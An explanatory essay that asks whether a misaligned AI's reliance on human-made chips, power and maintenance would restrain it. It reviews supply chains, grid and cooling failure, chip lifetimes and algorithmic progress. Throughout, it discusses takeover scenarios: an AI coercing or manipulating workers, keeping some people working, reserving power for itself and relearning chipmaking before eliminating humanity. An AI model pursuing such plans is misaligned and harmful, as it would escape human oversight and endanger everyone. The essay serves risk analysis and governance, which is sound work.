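# Would dependence on human-built chips and robots keep a misaligned AI in check?

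## What is the argument that an AI would need people to build its hardware?

AI systems run on specialised chips, which people design, manufacture, install in data centres, supply with electricity and replace when they fail. Some writers on AI risk conclude that a system that turned against people would be attacking those who keep it running, and that this dependence gives people some protection.

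The English novelist Samuel Butler made this argument about machines in 1863 in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, now in *Canterbury Pieces*. He wrote that machines could not kill people as people kill sheep, because they needed people to feed them, mend them and build their successors. But he still expected the machines to gain "the real supremacy over the world" and to keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs.

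The modern argument concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Most of these writers worry about a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs, whether or not people survive. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes the threat as AI systems "disempowering humans entirely".

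Compute is computing power, which engineers measure by the number of chips or by the operations they perform. Developers use it to train models and to run the finished models, which is called inference. Each running copy of a model uses some compute, so the stock of chips limits how many copies can run at once and how fast. The AI production stack is everything that goes into making and running AI: mines, materials, chip factories (called fabs), data centres, power plants and the people who work in them.

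### The argument in steps

In full, the argument runs like this:

1. What an AI system can do depends on the compute available to it.
2. Chips wear out, so the AI needs replacements, and it needs additional chips if its power is to grow.
3. People make the chips, power them and repair them.
4. So the AI cannot do without people.
5. So people keep a check on the AI.

Step 3 fairly describes the present. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that one company dominates the supply of chips for the most capable AI systems, another dominates their fabrication, and the fabs need components from still other firms. The paper also qualifies step 1, noting that if capable AI came to need much less compute, its physical dependence would fall toward that of ordinary software.

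Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because the fact that people do this work today doesn't show that an AI *cannot* do without them. That depends on what might replace them, including robots and simpler ways of making chips, and on how much time the AI has. Disagreements about AI risk often concern forecasts like this one. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what, and rarely over current facts.

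Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone. Butler wrote that machines depend on people as people depend on the lower animals, but cattle do not keep farmers in check. An AI's dependence on people would restrain it only if people could withhold what it needs, knew when to do so, and acted while they still could. Building the hardware does not by itself give people that ability. Compute governance, the use of control over chips and data centres to steer or restrain AI, is an attempt to provide it.

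### Three dependences and three conclusions

The claim that an AI needs people for its hardware covers three needs, which arise on very different timescales. Existing hardware needs electricity, cooling and repairs to keep running, and a data centre that loses its power supply stops as soon as its backup runs out. Replacing hardware is less urgent, because chips last for years and an AI could go that long without a working chip factory. Adding hardware is necessary only if the AI is to increase its numbers or abilities by using more chips.

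People also use the argument to conclude that a misaligned AI could not kill everyone, take power or become more capable. These are separate claims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and points out that avoiding one does not show that people have avoided the others.

The argument that killing everyone would be self-defeating for an AI depends on hardware upkeep and replacement. If either fails without human workers, an AI that killed everyone would eventually stop running. The argument does not depend on whether AI systems could grow in number without people, since a population that held steady would still outlive humanity. It also does not settle whether killing everyone is physically feasible, which RAND, an American research institute, examined in a 2025 study of extinction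 risk.

None of the three dependences bears directly on the conclusion about power. After a takeover that left people alive, they could go on running the power plants and the fabs, for wages or under threat. Human rulers have always lived off the labour of others. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment so that it can occur while people survive and even prosper. Even if an AI could not take power, people could still lose control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that sufficient disruption by AI could cause this without anything else gaining control.

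The conclusion about capability is only as strong as the link between capability and additions to the stock of chips. AI systems might improve AI algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, and the better systems might then improve the algorithms further, a process called a software feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this feedback separately from the available infrastructure. In that model, each level of capability requires some amount of compute to run. The infrastructure therefore limits which capabilities anyone can deploy, but it does not directly change the strength of the feedback at a given level of capability. So a shortage of chips might leave an AI with software it could not fully use, which is a weaker limit than being unable to improve.

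### The AI Impacts essay

The fullest short statement of the argument is "A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself", a 2023 essay by AI Impacts, which researches the long-term effects of AI. TAI stands for transformative AI, roughly an AI powerful enough to remake society. The essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose such a conflict, and that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's society would probably lose too.

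The argument is that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips. AI systems draw their electricity from outside, people run the power plants, and someone has to manufacture replacements for the grid's many parts when they break. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip on which most AI runs, at about five to seven years. Replacements must come from one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with steps scattered around the world and only a few key firms at each.

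The last part of the argument is that much of what chipmakers know is tacit knowledge, which workers have learned by practice and nobody has written down. They pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs.

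These claims are about upkeep and replacement, the kinds of dependence that matter for a conclusion about extinction. But some are much more urgent than others. A failing grid would be an immediate problem for an AI, while a chip lifetime of five to seven years would give an AI with power and some working robots time to try to learn what the dead engineers knew.

AI Impacts takes up four objections.

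AI Impacts accepts that an AI might work out how to do everything by itself, but argues that the AI could be confident of this only after testing every skill in practice. If it killed everyone first, it would be risking its future on abilities it had never tried. Robots as dexterous as people would reduce this risk but not remove it, because most people have good hands and still take years to learn a trade.

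If the AI ran the tests first, people would notice. It is hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is deceiving its developers about its goals, but much easier to tell whether it is manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid. People might even ask an AI to prove that it could rebuild itself, for instance by designing von Neumann probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves), which AI Impacts calls an obviously dangerous request.

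This second answer looks like the weakest of the four because it depends on people seeing an AI running a fab as a warning sign. If chipmakers hand their fabs over to AI because it is cheaper, the tests will happen openly and with shareholders' approval. Butler anticipated this problem in 1863, when he remarked that machines might one day learn to reproduce because "man's interest lies in that direction".

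The third objection is that the AI could enslave or persuade the people who have the skills, and keep them until it had learned the skills itself. AI Impacts answers that the AI would need all of the relevant people around the world, which is much harder than winning over a small group it chose. That is true while many people are needed, but the answer weakens as machines take over their jobs. It also addresses only whether the AI could secure those workers, and an AI that had done so would already have a great deal of power.

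A last objection is that an AI might not care whether it dooms itself. AI Impacts replies that the scenario assumes an AI with long-term goals, which it could not pursue after its own destruction. The argument would not apply to an AI without long-term goals, but such an AI would also have less reason to kill anyone. The usual reason to expect an AI to kill people is instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different long-term goals to require the same means, such as resources and continued operation. AI Impacts concedes that its reply does not cover every case, since some people commit murder-suicide and an AI could do the equivalent.

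A commenter under the essay agreed that a power-seeking AI would need the Earth to stay habitable for people for at least some time, and found it an interesting question how long. But the commenter thought the essay did little to help answer it, because it didn't consider how an AI that faced these problems and wanted to solve them would look for ways around them. As a result, the commenter argued, the essay missed obvious partial remedies and overstated the difficulties in many places.

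Readers of the copy on the forum LessWrong, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, proposed several such remedies. An AI might keep a fraction of humanity at work, find a much simpler way to manufacture something to run on, or already have enough automated industry to give it years to learn the rest. One reader expected the cheapest and quickest route to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations. Nobody in the thread showed that any of these would work. But the commenter's complaint about method seems right, because a list of things an AI cannot do today is little help in estimating how long a capable planner would take to get round them.

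Another reader objected that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would surely have secured its independence from people already, or would at least foresee the problem. If so, dependence on human-built hardware protects people mainly against systems too weak to carry out the attack.

Another LessWrong reader described an intermediate case, in which a system is capable enough to seize computers, communications and power but too careless to think through what would follow. It does enormous damage, later needs some maintenance, and finds nobody left to do it. The system does depend on people, but this doesn't restrain it, because dependence can deter only a system that takes it into account.

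### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra 2026), an essay in Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines the point at which AI would no longer need people. Any protection that depends on this need would end there. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep multiplying without limit even after the sudden death of every person on Earth. The population includes the AI systems, their chips, the industry that produces and powers the chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

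Cotra chose this milestone for two reasons. The first was dissatisfaction with the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The commentator Dean Ball had claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI already. Cotra disagreed, but she thought the dispute was unproductive because phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" mean different things to different people. By contrast, everybody can picture a world in which machines carry on after all the people have died. The second reason was that an AI would have to be self-sufficient before it wiped out everyone, or it would destroy itself too.

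According to Cotra, AIs would have to repair and eventually replace the physical infrastructure they run on just to avoid powering down. They could at first multiply by making their code more efficient or distilling themselves into smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would need to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, and construct buildings and power sources. Over a longer period, they would also have to cope with scarce materials and their own pollution. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems clearly lacked the capabilities for this.

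The definition depends on deployment as well as ability. AI systems might be able to run every part of the stack and still fail the test because people had kept control of the power plants. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to race to automate as soon as the technology allows, and says that anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future. Because deployment matters, people could also in principle choose to preserve the dependence. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, proposed banning humanoid robots, and other robots that do physical work only people can now do, partly so that computers would still need people to maintain them.

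Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it securely while still relying on people for key physical tasks. She also thinks they could plausibly become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place. Until AI is self-sufficient, its dependence on people protects humanity only from extinction, and only if the AI wants to survive.

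### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Dependence on people can shrink long before it ends. In a later essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes three thresholds, which she illustrates with farming. If every farm worker stopped work, the tractors and harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100%, as it would have in the year 1000. If the machines disappeared instead, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines each produce little without the other.

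Let *h* be the loss in output from removing the people in a sector, and *m* the loss from removing the machines. The sector reaches adequacy when *h* first drops below 100%, meaning the machines can produce something by themselves, however slowly and badly. It reaches parity when *m* first exceeds *h*, so that losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when *h* turns negative, meaning output rises when the people leave. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a person working with a chess program can do no better than defer to it on every move.

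Farming shows why adequacy is the threshold that matters for an AI's survival. With *m* above 90%, farmers rely almost completely on their machines, yet the machines cannot bring in a harvest without people. Automation of fabs or power plants could also advance rapidly and still leave them unable to run without people.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research, which is the work of making better models, and AI production, which is the whole physical stack. She expects these two sectors to set the pace for the others. Each has three milestones, and she expects research to reach its three first. She thinks research adequacy is very close and may even have been reached already. In her account, the resulting AI systems would learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking, from far less data. Production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and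 building enough machines for it to operate.

The argument is affected by the order in which AI stops depending on different kinds of human work. AI research could stop depending on human researchers while every fab and power station still depended on human workers. That would seriously weaken the conclusion that AI could not become more capable without people, but not the conclusion that it could not survive without them.

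Production adequacy is a slightly lower bar than self-sufficiency. Suppose that the stack, with no people left to run it, made one new chip for every ten that failed. It would meet the bar for adequacy because its output would be above zero, but the AI population would still dwindle. For self-sufficiency, production has to outpace wear. Production supremacy is a much higher bar than either. Cotra thinks that by then every country would rely on an automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to.

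An outsider would have trouble seeing any of this happen. Cotra notes that nobody will hand research over to AI when it first becomes barely adequate, because teams of people and AI will still do far better, so that moment will pass without a test. This applies even more to production, because nobody will send power station staff home just to test whether AI can manage without them.

In the debate with Lee, Cotra raises milestones weaker than full self-sufficiency, on which their forecasts differ by decades. These milestones concern how many people a given population of AI systems needs, and whether those people need expertise. People wearing head cameras and earpieces might do some of the physical work by following an AI's detailed instructions. Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether the number is a million or a thousand, since an AI could get a few thousand workers through coercion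 or willing defection. She would like someone to map the whole stack and track the number over time. She guesses that it is tens of millions today.

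## How much human work keeps AI hardware running, and what would fail first without it?

Company reports and official statistics cover parts of the map that Cotra wants someone to draw. The easiest way to combine them is to follow one chip from the quartz mine to the data centre.

### From quartz to wafer

Chipmakers build chips on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon. Manufacturers melt the silicon in a quartz crucible at more than 1,400°C, dip in a seed crystal and slowly pull it up while turning it, so that the melt solidifies into a cylinder. The American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing* explains that the crucible has to be very pure too, because impurities in the quartz would leach into the silicon. Manufacturers use each crucible only once, so they need a steady supply.

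The American Ceramic Society estimates that roughly 70–90% of crucible-grade quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Two companies produce it there. According to CRU's *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic*, those two and one Chinese firm accounted for about 85% of shipments of high-purity quartz in 2023.

High-purity quartz is a real chokepoint, but a softer one than it first looks, because an AI that cared more about survival than price would have options that today's buyers ignore. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, finds no *economic* substitute for most uses. Factory-grown quartz would work, but few buyers use it because it costs so much. China announced more than 35 million tons of reserves in April 2025, and early tests reportedly reached a purity of 99.995%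 to 99.998%, compared with more than 99.999% at Spruce Pine.

Stockpiles also reduce the impact when a mine stops. After Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine in September 2024, both quartz producers there halted operations. Jabil's *Alert update on quartz supply chain disruptions* nevertheless reported that one of them, The Quartz Corp, was confident it would avoid a supply disruption.

Chemical companies refine the silicon for chips into polysilicon. WACKER's *Annual Report 2025* describes the German firm as the leading polysilicon supplier to chipmakers, based on its own analyses. Other firms turn polysilicon into wafers, and Quartr's *Siltronic (WAF) Investor presentation summary* puts the combined market share of the five largest at 75%. One of the five, Siltronic, opened a highly automated €2 billion plant in Singapore in 2024.

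### From wafer to finished chip

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns onto a wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers. One of its current EUV models can process 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor.

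Lithography machines print circuit patterns on chips automatically, but people build, install and maintain the machines. ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new lithography machines in 2025. It also earned €8.2 billion, a quarter of its total sales, from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already owned.

ASML itself relies on a single supplier, Carl Zeiss, for the optics in its EUV machines, and has lent the German company money to expand. The blog longform.social, based on its reading of ASML's accounts, puts the outstanding loans at €1.9 billion at the end of 2025 and says a second source for such parts would be economically infeasible.

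The machines go to fabs, and for advanced AI chips that mostly means the fabs of the Taiwanese company TSMC. Its annual report for 2025 describes factories where an automated system carries wafers from machine to machine, software schedules the work, and AI looks for defects and failing equipment. TSMC still had 90,557 employees at the end of that year:

| Type of job | Employees |
|---|---|
| Managers | 9,582 |
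| Professionals | 44,690 |
| Assistant engineers and clerical staff | 11,368 |
| Technicians | 24,917 |

The total overstates how many people a fab needs to keep making the same chips, because it includes research and sales staff. The number of technicians is probably a better measure of the hands-on work. In his debate with Cotra, Lee expects that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks and that people stay on the night shift because machines sometimes need fixing. If he is right, most of the remaining work is irregular and harder to automate.

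Some steps in the chain have several suppliers. TSMC lists five major suppliers for each of its main groups of materials (wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases and polishing supplies). It could lose one supplier in a group and buy from the other four, but only one company sells new EUV machines.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Packaging then joins the processor and the memory into one component so that data can move quickly between them. TSMC does much of the packaging itself. It is still extending its automated transport from the fabs to its packaging plants, and developed a new wafer carrier to do this.

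### From chip to data centre

Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the packaged chips on boards and assemble the boards into servers. Technicians then fix racks of servers in place in a data centre and connect them to power, network cables and, increasingly, coolant pipes. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, so the coolant pumps have to run whenever the chips do.

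A data centre needs few people once its equipment is installed. Software distributes the computing work and moves it away from faulty machines, so even a large site may have at most a few hundred permanent staff. They replace failed servers and cables, clean filters, treat the cooling water, and test and refuel the backup generators. Contractors do the larger repairs.

Power stations vary more in how much human work they need. US regulations require a nuclear plant with one operating reactor to have at least two licensed senior operators and two other licensed operators on every shift. The plant also shuts down every 18 to 24 months for refuelling, which takes hundreds of additional workers. Coal plants need people to keep the fuel moving and clear away the ash. But many hydroelectric stations, wind farms and solar farms have nobody on site much of the time, and operators control them remotely.

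### What would fail first

Suppose everyone died at once, leaving AI systems in control of the computer networks but without any robots. A capable AI could read instruments and send commands, which is much of the work in a control room, but it could not do physical jobs such as changing a fuse.

Without human work, the electricity grid would probably fail first. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and a local fault can spread across a continent. In August 2003, an alarm system failed in an Ohio control room without the operators noticing, while power lines sagged into trees that nobody had cut back. About an hour after the first of those lines shut down, a cascade of failures cut off power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. An AI monitoring the lines might well have spotted the problem in time, but it would still have needed people to trim the trees.

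Grids also collapse when competent people are running them. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Engineers restored Spain's transmission grid by about 4 a.m. the next day, using hydroelectric plants and connections to France and Morocco. Restarting a dead grid requires a source of power and may also require crews at power stations and substations, so a blackout on that scale might never end if everyone were dead.

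Any estimate of how soon the grid would collapse is guesswork. Coal plants would burn through the fuel in their bunkers within hours or days. Reactors without operators would eventually shut down automatically, and gas plants could run for as long as pipeline pressure held. An AI that had planned ahead might keep its power much longer by disconnecting nearly all customers and reserving one hydroelectric station for one data centre. This could conceivably last for months or years, until debris blocked the water intake or a transformer failed. So the early collapse of the grid as a whole doesn't mean that every AI system would lose power early.

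Most data centres have only short-term backup power. Batteries supply power until diesel generators start, which takes a few minutes or less. The generators commonly have enough fuel on site to run for a day or a few days before somebody has to deliver more.

Cooling would stop if the power failed, and it can also fail on its own. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago halted trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest futures exchanges, for about ten hours. Modern chips slow down and then switch off when they overheat, so losing cooling would usually stop an AI without destroying its hardware. But the hardware would be of little use if nobody could repair the pumps. Even with a secure power supply, cooling seems likely to cause trouble within months without maintenance, as filters clog, seals leak and the water goes untreated.

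Without human maintenance, networks would fail piece by piece. Lee's examples of work that is hard to do without people on site include climbing telephone poles to replace fibre optic cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. Specialised ships repair the roughly 150 to 200 faults that undersea cables suffer worldwide each year. Traffic can take other routes at first, so data centres would probably lose contact with one another gradually. This would be a serious problem for an AI that depended on many sites working together, but a minor one for an AI that fitted into a single building.

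Servers come next in the order, and Meta published good figures from the cluster it used to train Llama 3, which ran up to 16,384 GPUs at a time. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, failures in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 72, and network switches and cables caused 35. Software handled almost all of the 419, and the training needed significant manual intervention only three times.

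If an AI had no human help, the software could still restart its work on other machines, but it couldn't replace the broken ones. The cluster would therefore shrink steadily, and faster than the chips themselves failed, because a dead power supply or a leaking pipe can disable a server full of working GPUs.

Production of new chips would stop almost immediately, because a fab needs uninterrupted power and regular deliveries of materials. TSMC alone uses nearly 10% of Taiwan's electricity, according to Focus Taiwan. But the halt in production would matter to an AI only once its existing chips failed.

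### How long do chips last?

Estimates of how long chips last differ largely because some refer to economic life and others to physical failure. AI Impacts gives a GPU five to seven years, while others claim that chips could keep working for decades.

Cloud companies typically write off the cost of a server over five or six years. By then newer chips do far more work for the same electricity, so an owner with limited power and floor space has good reason to remove old chips that still function. An AI with no source of new chips would lack that reason, and how long its hardware lasted would depend on how fast the chips broke.

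Let *f* be the fraction of working chips that fail for good each year. If *f* stays constant and nobody repairs or replaces anything, the share left after *t* years is

(1 − *f*)^*t*

and the time until half are gone is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *f*). The table varies *f*:

| Annual failure rate | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 69 years |
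| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 23 years |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13.5 years |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 15% | 7.3 years |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 3.1 years |

The 9% row is illustrative, but it is in line with failures in Meta's cluster. GPU and memory failures there totaled 220 in 54 days, or 1.3% of the 16,384 GPUs. At that pace, about 9% would fail in a year.

As an estimate of permanent losses this is probably too high. An interruption to training isn't the same as a dead chip, since a restart or a repair brings some GPUs back. Electronics also tend to fail more often when they are new. There are reasons to expect a higher figure too. Ageing parts wear out, so *f* would rise at some point, and chips in a poorly cooled building would age faster. The formula also leaves out the working GPUs that become stranded in broken servers. (Moving them to other servers would help, but that takes hands.)

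If 9% of GPUs fail each year, a typical one lasts about seven years, and 15% of the original stock, or 150,000 of every million, is still running after twenty. Both accounts of chip life could be correct, because one describes when the average chip fails or stops being worth running, and the other describes how long some chips survive. The survivors matter more for the argument about extinction. They could be enough for an AI that only had to keep running while it learned to make more chips, though far too few for one that needed its full original stock.

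In the scenario without robots, power and cooling would almost certainly fail long before the chips did, so an AI would not have twenty years by default. The formula gives the longest an AI could last if it had already found a way to keep its buildings running.

### Could an AI relearn how to make chips?

Such an AI would still have to know how to run a fab. In Lee's thought experiment, the chip workers vanish but the rest of humanity keeps its power stations and its engineers from other fields, so only knowledge is missing. He thinks a restart could still take decades because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that keep one machine from causing a certain problem.

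Cotra replies that she expects developers to have trained AI systems on this tacit knowledge by the time the question arises, because automating the Taiwanese worker's job would be profitable. They would use reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. She adds that AI systems might become very good at picking up unfamiliar work. They would study the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

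Lee questioned how strong the profit motive would be. A chipmaker that replaced its workers would save their salaries, but he doubted that its fabs would run dramatically faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, answered that a lack of trained people is holding back new fabs in the United States, and Cotra added that AI companies want more chips than TSMC is preparing to make. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that the main obstacle was expertise that is hard to write down. This is a good point against Cotra's first reply, because if he is right, the knowledge most worth automating is also the hardest to turn into training data.

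TSMC writes down a great deal of its know-how in a form that an AI could use. Since 2013 it has run an internal register of trade secrets, in which employees had entered 656,387 by the end of 2025. It is also using software to turn years of manufacturing experience into standard procedures. But its employees presumably also know things that aren't written down. They have been there for 8.9 years on average, and the company's approach to training assigns 70% of learning to experience, 20% to feedback and guidance, and only 10% to formal education.

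ASML has had to recover lost knowledge about its own products. It introduced the PAS 5500 lithography machine in the early 1990s, and nearly all of these machines are still in use. ASML's *Strategic report* describes a programme, now about ten years old, to keep them running until at least 2035. Some of the electronics are obsolete, suppliers are withdrawing support, and the engineers who understood the machines are retiring. ASML's staff have been recovering documents, reverse-engineering old parts and testing replacements extensively.

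This looks like a small version of Lee's problem, and people are solving it. But they have big advantages, because ASML and many of its suppliers are still in business and the machines are far simpler than those that print today's AI chips. The case shows that engineers can work out some lost knowledge from the hardware itself, which supports Cotra's view, but also that knowledge disappears even inside a rich company trying to keep it.

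Moving chip production to a new country is a closer test, because new workers have to learn to run advanced machines. TSMC announced its first advanced fab in Arizona in May 2020 and planned to begin production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, citing a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. The fab began volume production in late 2024, and its share of working chips was soon comparable to that in Taiwan. A TSMC fab in Kumamoto, Japan, was faster to set up, but it makes older types of chip. Its construction started in 2022 and production began at the end of 2024.

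Lee can cite the technicians TSMC still needed to send even though it had the money, the machines and all of its own documents. TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*, relying on the trade publication DigiTimes, reports that the company has now sent out almost every team in Taiwan that it can spare. If that second-hand report is accurate, the supply of experienced people limits how many fabs TSMC can start at once.

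Cotra can cite the Arizona timeline as support. With teachers on hand, a new workforce reached the Taiwanese standard less than five years after TSMC announced its first fab there, and construction took up much of that time. The second fab may be quicker. Manufacturing Dive reports that its building is complete, that TSMC plans to install the tools later in 2026, and that the company has brought the production schedule forward.

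In both transfers, the newcomers could always ask someone who knew, so neither reproduces the thought experiment. They suggest that people with teachers need a few years or so at best, and would need longer without them. How much longer an AI would need depends heavily on what happens before the people disappear. An AI that had already spent years diagnosing faults and choosing settings inside TSMC's fabs would be in much the same position as the technicians sent to Arizona, while one that had only read the textbooks would be in the position of Lee's survivors.

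Even Lee's "decades" of relearning might not be fatal to the AI. If relearning took twenty years and chips failed at 9% a year, the AI would have 15% of its original chips left, though at 20% a year it would have only 1%. It would also have to keep its power and cooling running throughout, and rebuild the supply of quartz, gases, optics and spare parts that the fabs consume. That work takes a great deal of labor, and an AI that had killed everyone would have only the robots it had built beforehand to do it.

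## Could an AI become more capable without more chips?

An AI that kept its existing chips running would survive, but it might not become more capable. AI systems have improved over the past decade because developers used more chips and used each chip better. Developers nearly always did both at once, so it is hard to tell how much using chips better would achieve by itself.

### How fast compute is growing

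Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were in operation.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

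Counting operations alone understates the recent gains. Memory and the links between chips also limit how fast AI agents work through long tasks. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

Growth in chip production depends on the few firms that run advanced fabs, make high-bandwidth memory and package chips. Running the chips also takes power, and AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Money is also getting tighter. The same page projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would need savings or outside funding to keep up the pace. Local opposition is a smaller obstacle, though *The Economics of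 Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

Forecasts differ widely beyond the next year or two. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projected that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Reaching that total from 20 million at the end of 2025 would require growth of about 2.2 times a year, slightly less than the recent growth in sales. In August 2024, Epoch AI projected that 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents would be available for training in 2030, with packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main constraints. It also projected that 2 to 45 gigawatts of power would be available that year for a training run spread over several American sites.

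Simple extrapolation gives an even wider range. Starting from 20 million H100-equivalents, the stock would reach about 150 million by the end of 2030 if it grew 1.5-fold each year, and about 2 billion if it grew 2.5-fold. The higher figure is hard to believe because of the power it would need. According to Epoch AI, the data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power. At that ratio, 2 billion would need about 3,100 gigawatts, close to the average output of all the world's power stations today. Chips are becoming more efficient, but probably not quickly enough to make 2 billion practical by 2030.

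### More from the same chips

Developers can save compute in training or in inference. In training, a better algorithm reaches the same skill level with fewer operations. Cunningham and colleagues cite GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Matching its accuracy at predicting text in 2026 took about 1/700 of the training time it took in 2019, an improvement of roughly 2.5 times a year.

In inference, developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, or use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. They can also improve the software that divides work among the chips. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes this software as improving continually, which raises the output of chips already installed.

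Estimates of the yearly gain run from under 3 times to several hundred, largely because they measure different things:

| What the estimate measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute needed for a given accuracy at predicting text, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Training compute needed for a given capability, counting the whole development process | 3.5× or 10× |
| Training compute needed for a given score across many benchmarks | about 6× |
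| Training compute needed to catch up with a capability that another model already has | 16× to 60× |
| Price of inference at a given level of performance | 9× to 900× |

The first estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024. The two in the second row, from Parker Whitfill and colleagues in 2025 and from Ho in 2026, also include improvements made after initial training. The estimate of 16 to 60 times comes from Aaron Scher's 2025 LessWrong post on catch-up progress. Epoch AI gives the range for inference prices, which also fall when hardware gets cheaper or sellers accept lower profits.

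The estimates near the bottom of the table mean that an AI with no new chips could run more copies, not smarter ones. A developer catching up can train on text written by a stronger model and copy methods that others have already tested, but a developer at the frontier can't. The estimates of 3 to 10 times are therefore a better guide to how quickly an AI might reach *new* capabilities on old chips, though even those come from years when compute was growing fast.

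Some gains also come from using more compute at inference rather than in training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. But they use many more operations per answer, so an AI with a fixed stock of chips would have to run fewer copies of itself to gain this ability.

### Do the gains depend on growing scale?

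If algorithms have improved mainly because compute was growing, a halt in chip production would slow software progress too. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that premise in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by trying to account for Ho and colleagues' finding that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers began with a small language model, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the innovations they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects. They then added other researchers' estimates for better data and other innovations they couldn't easily test themselves, which brought the total to about 76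 and left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

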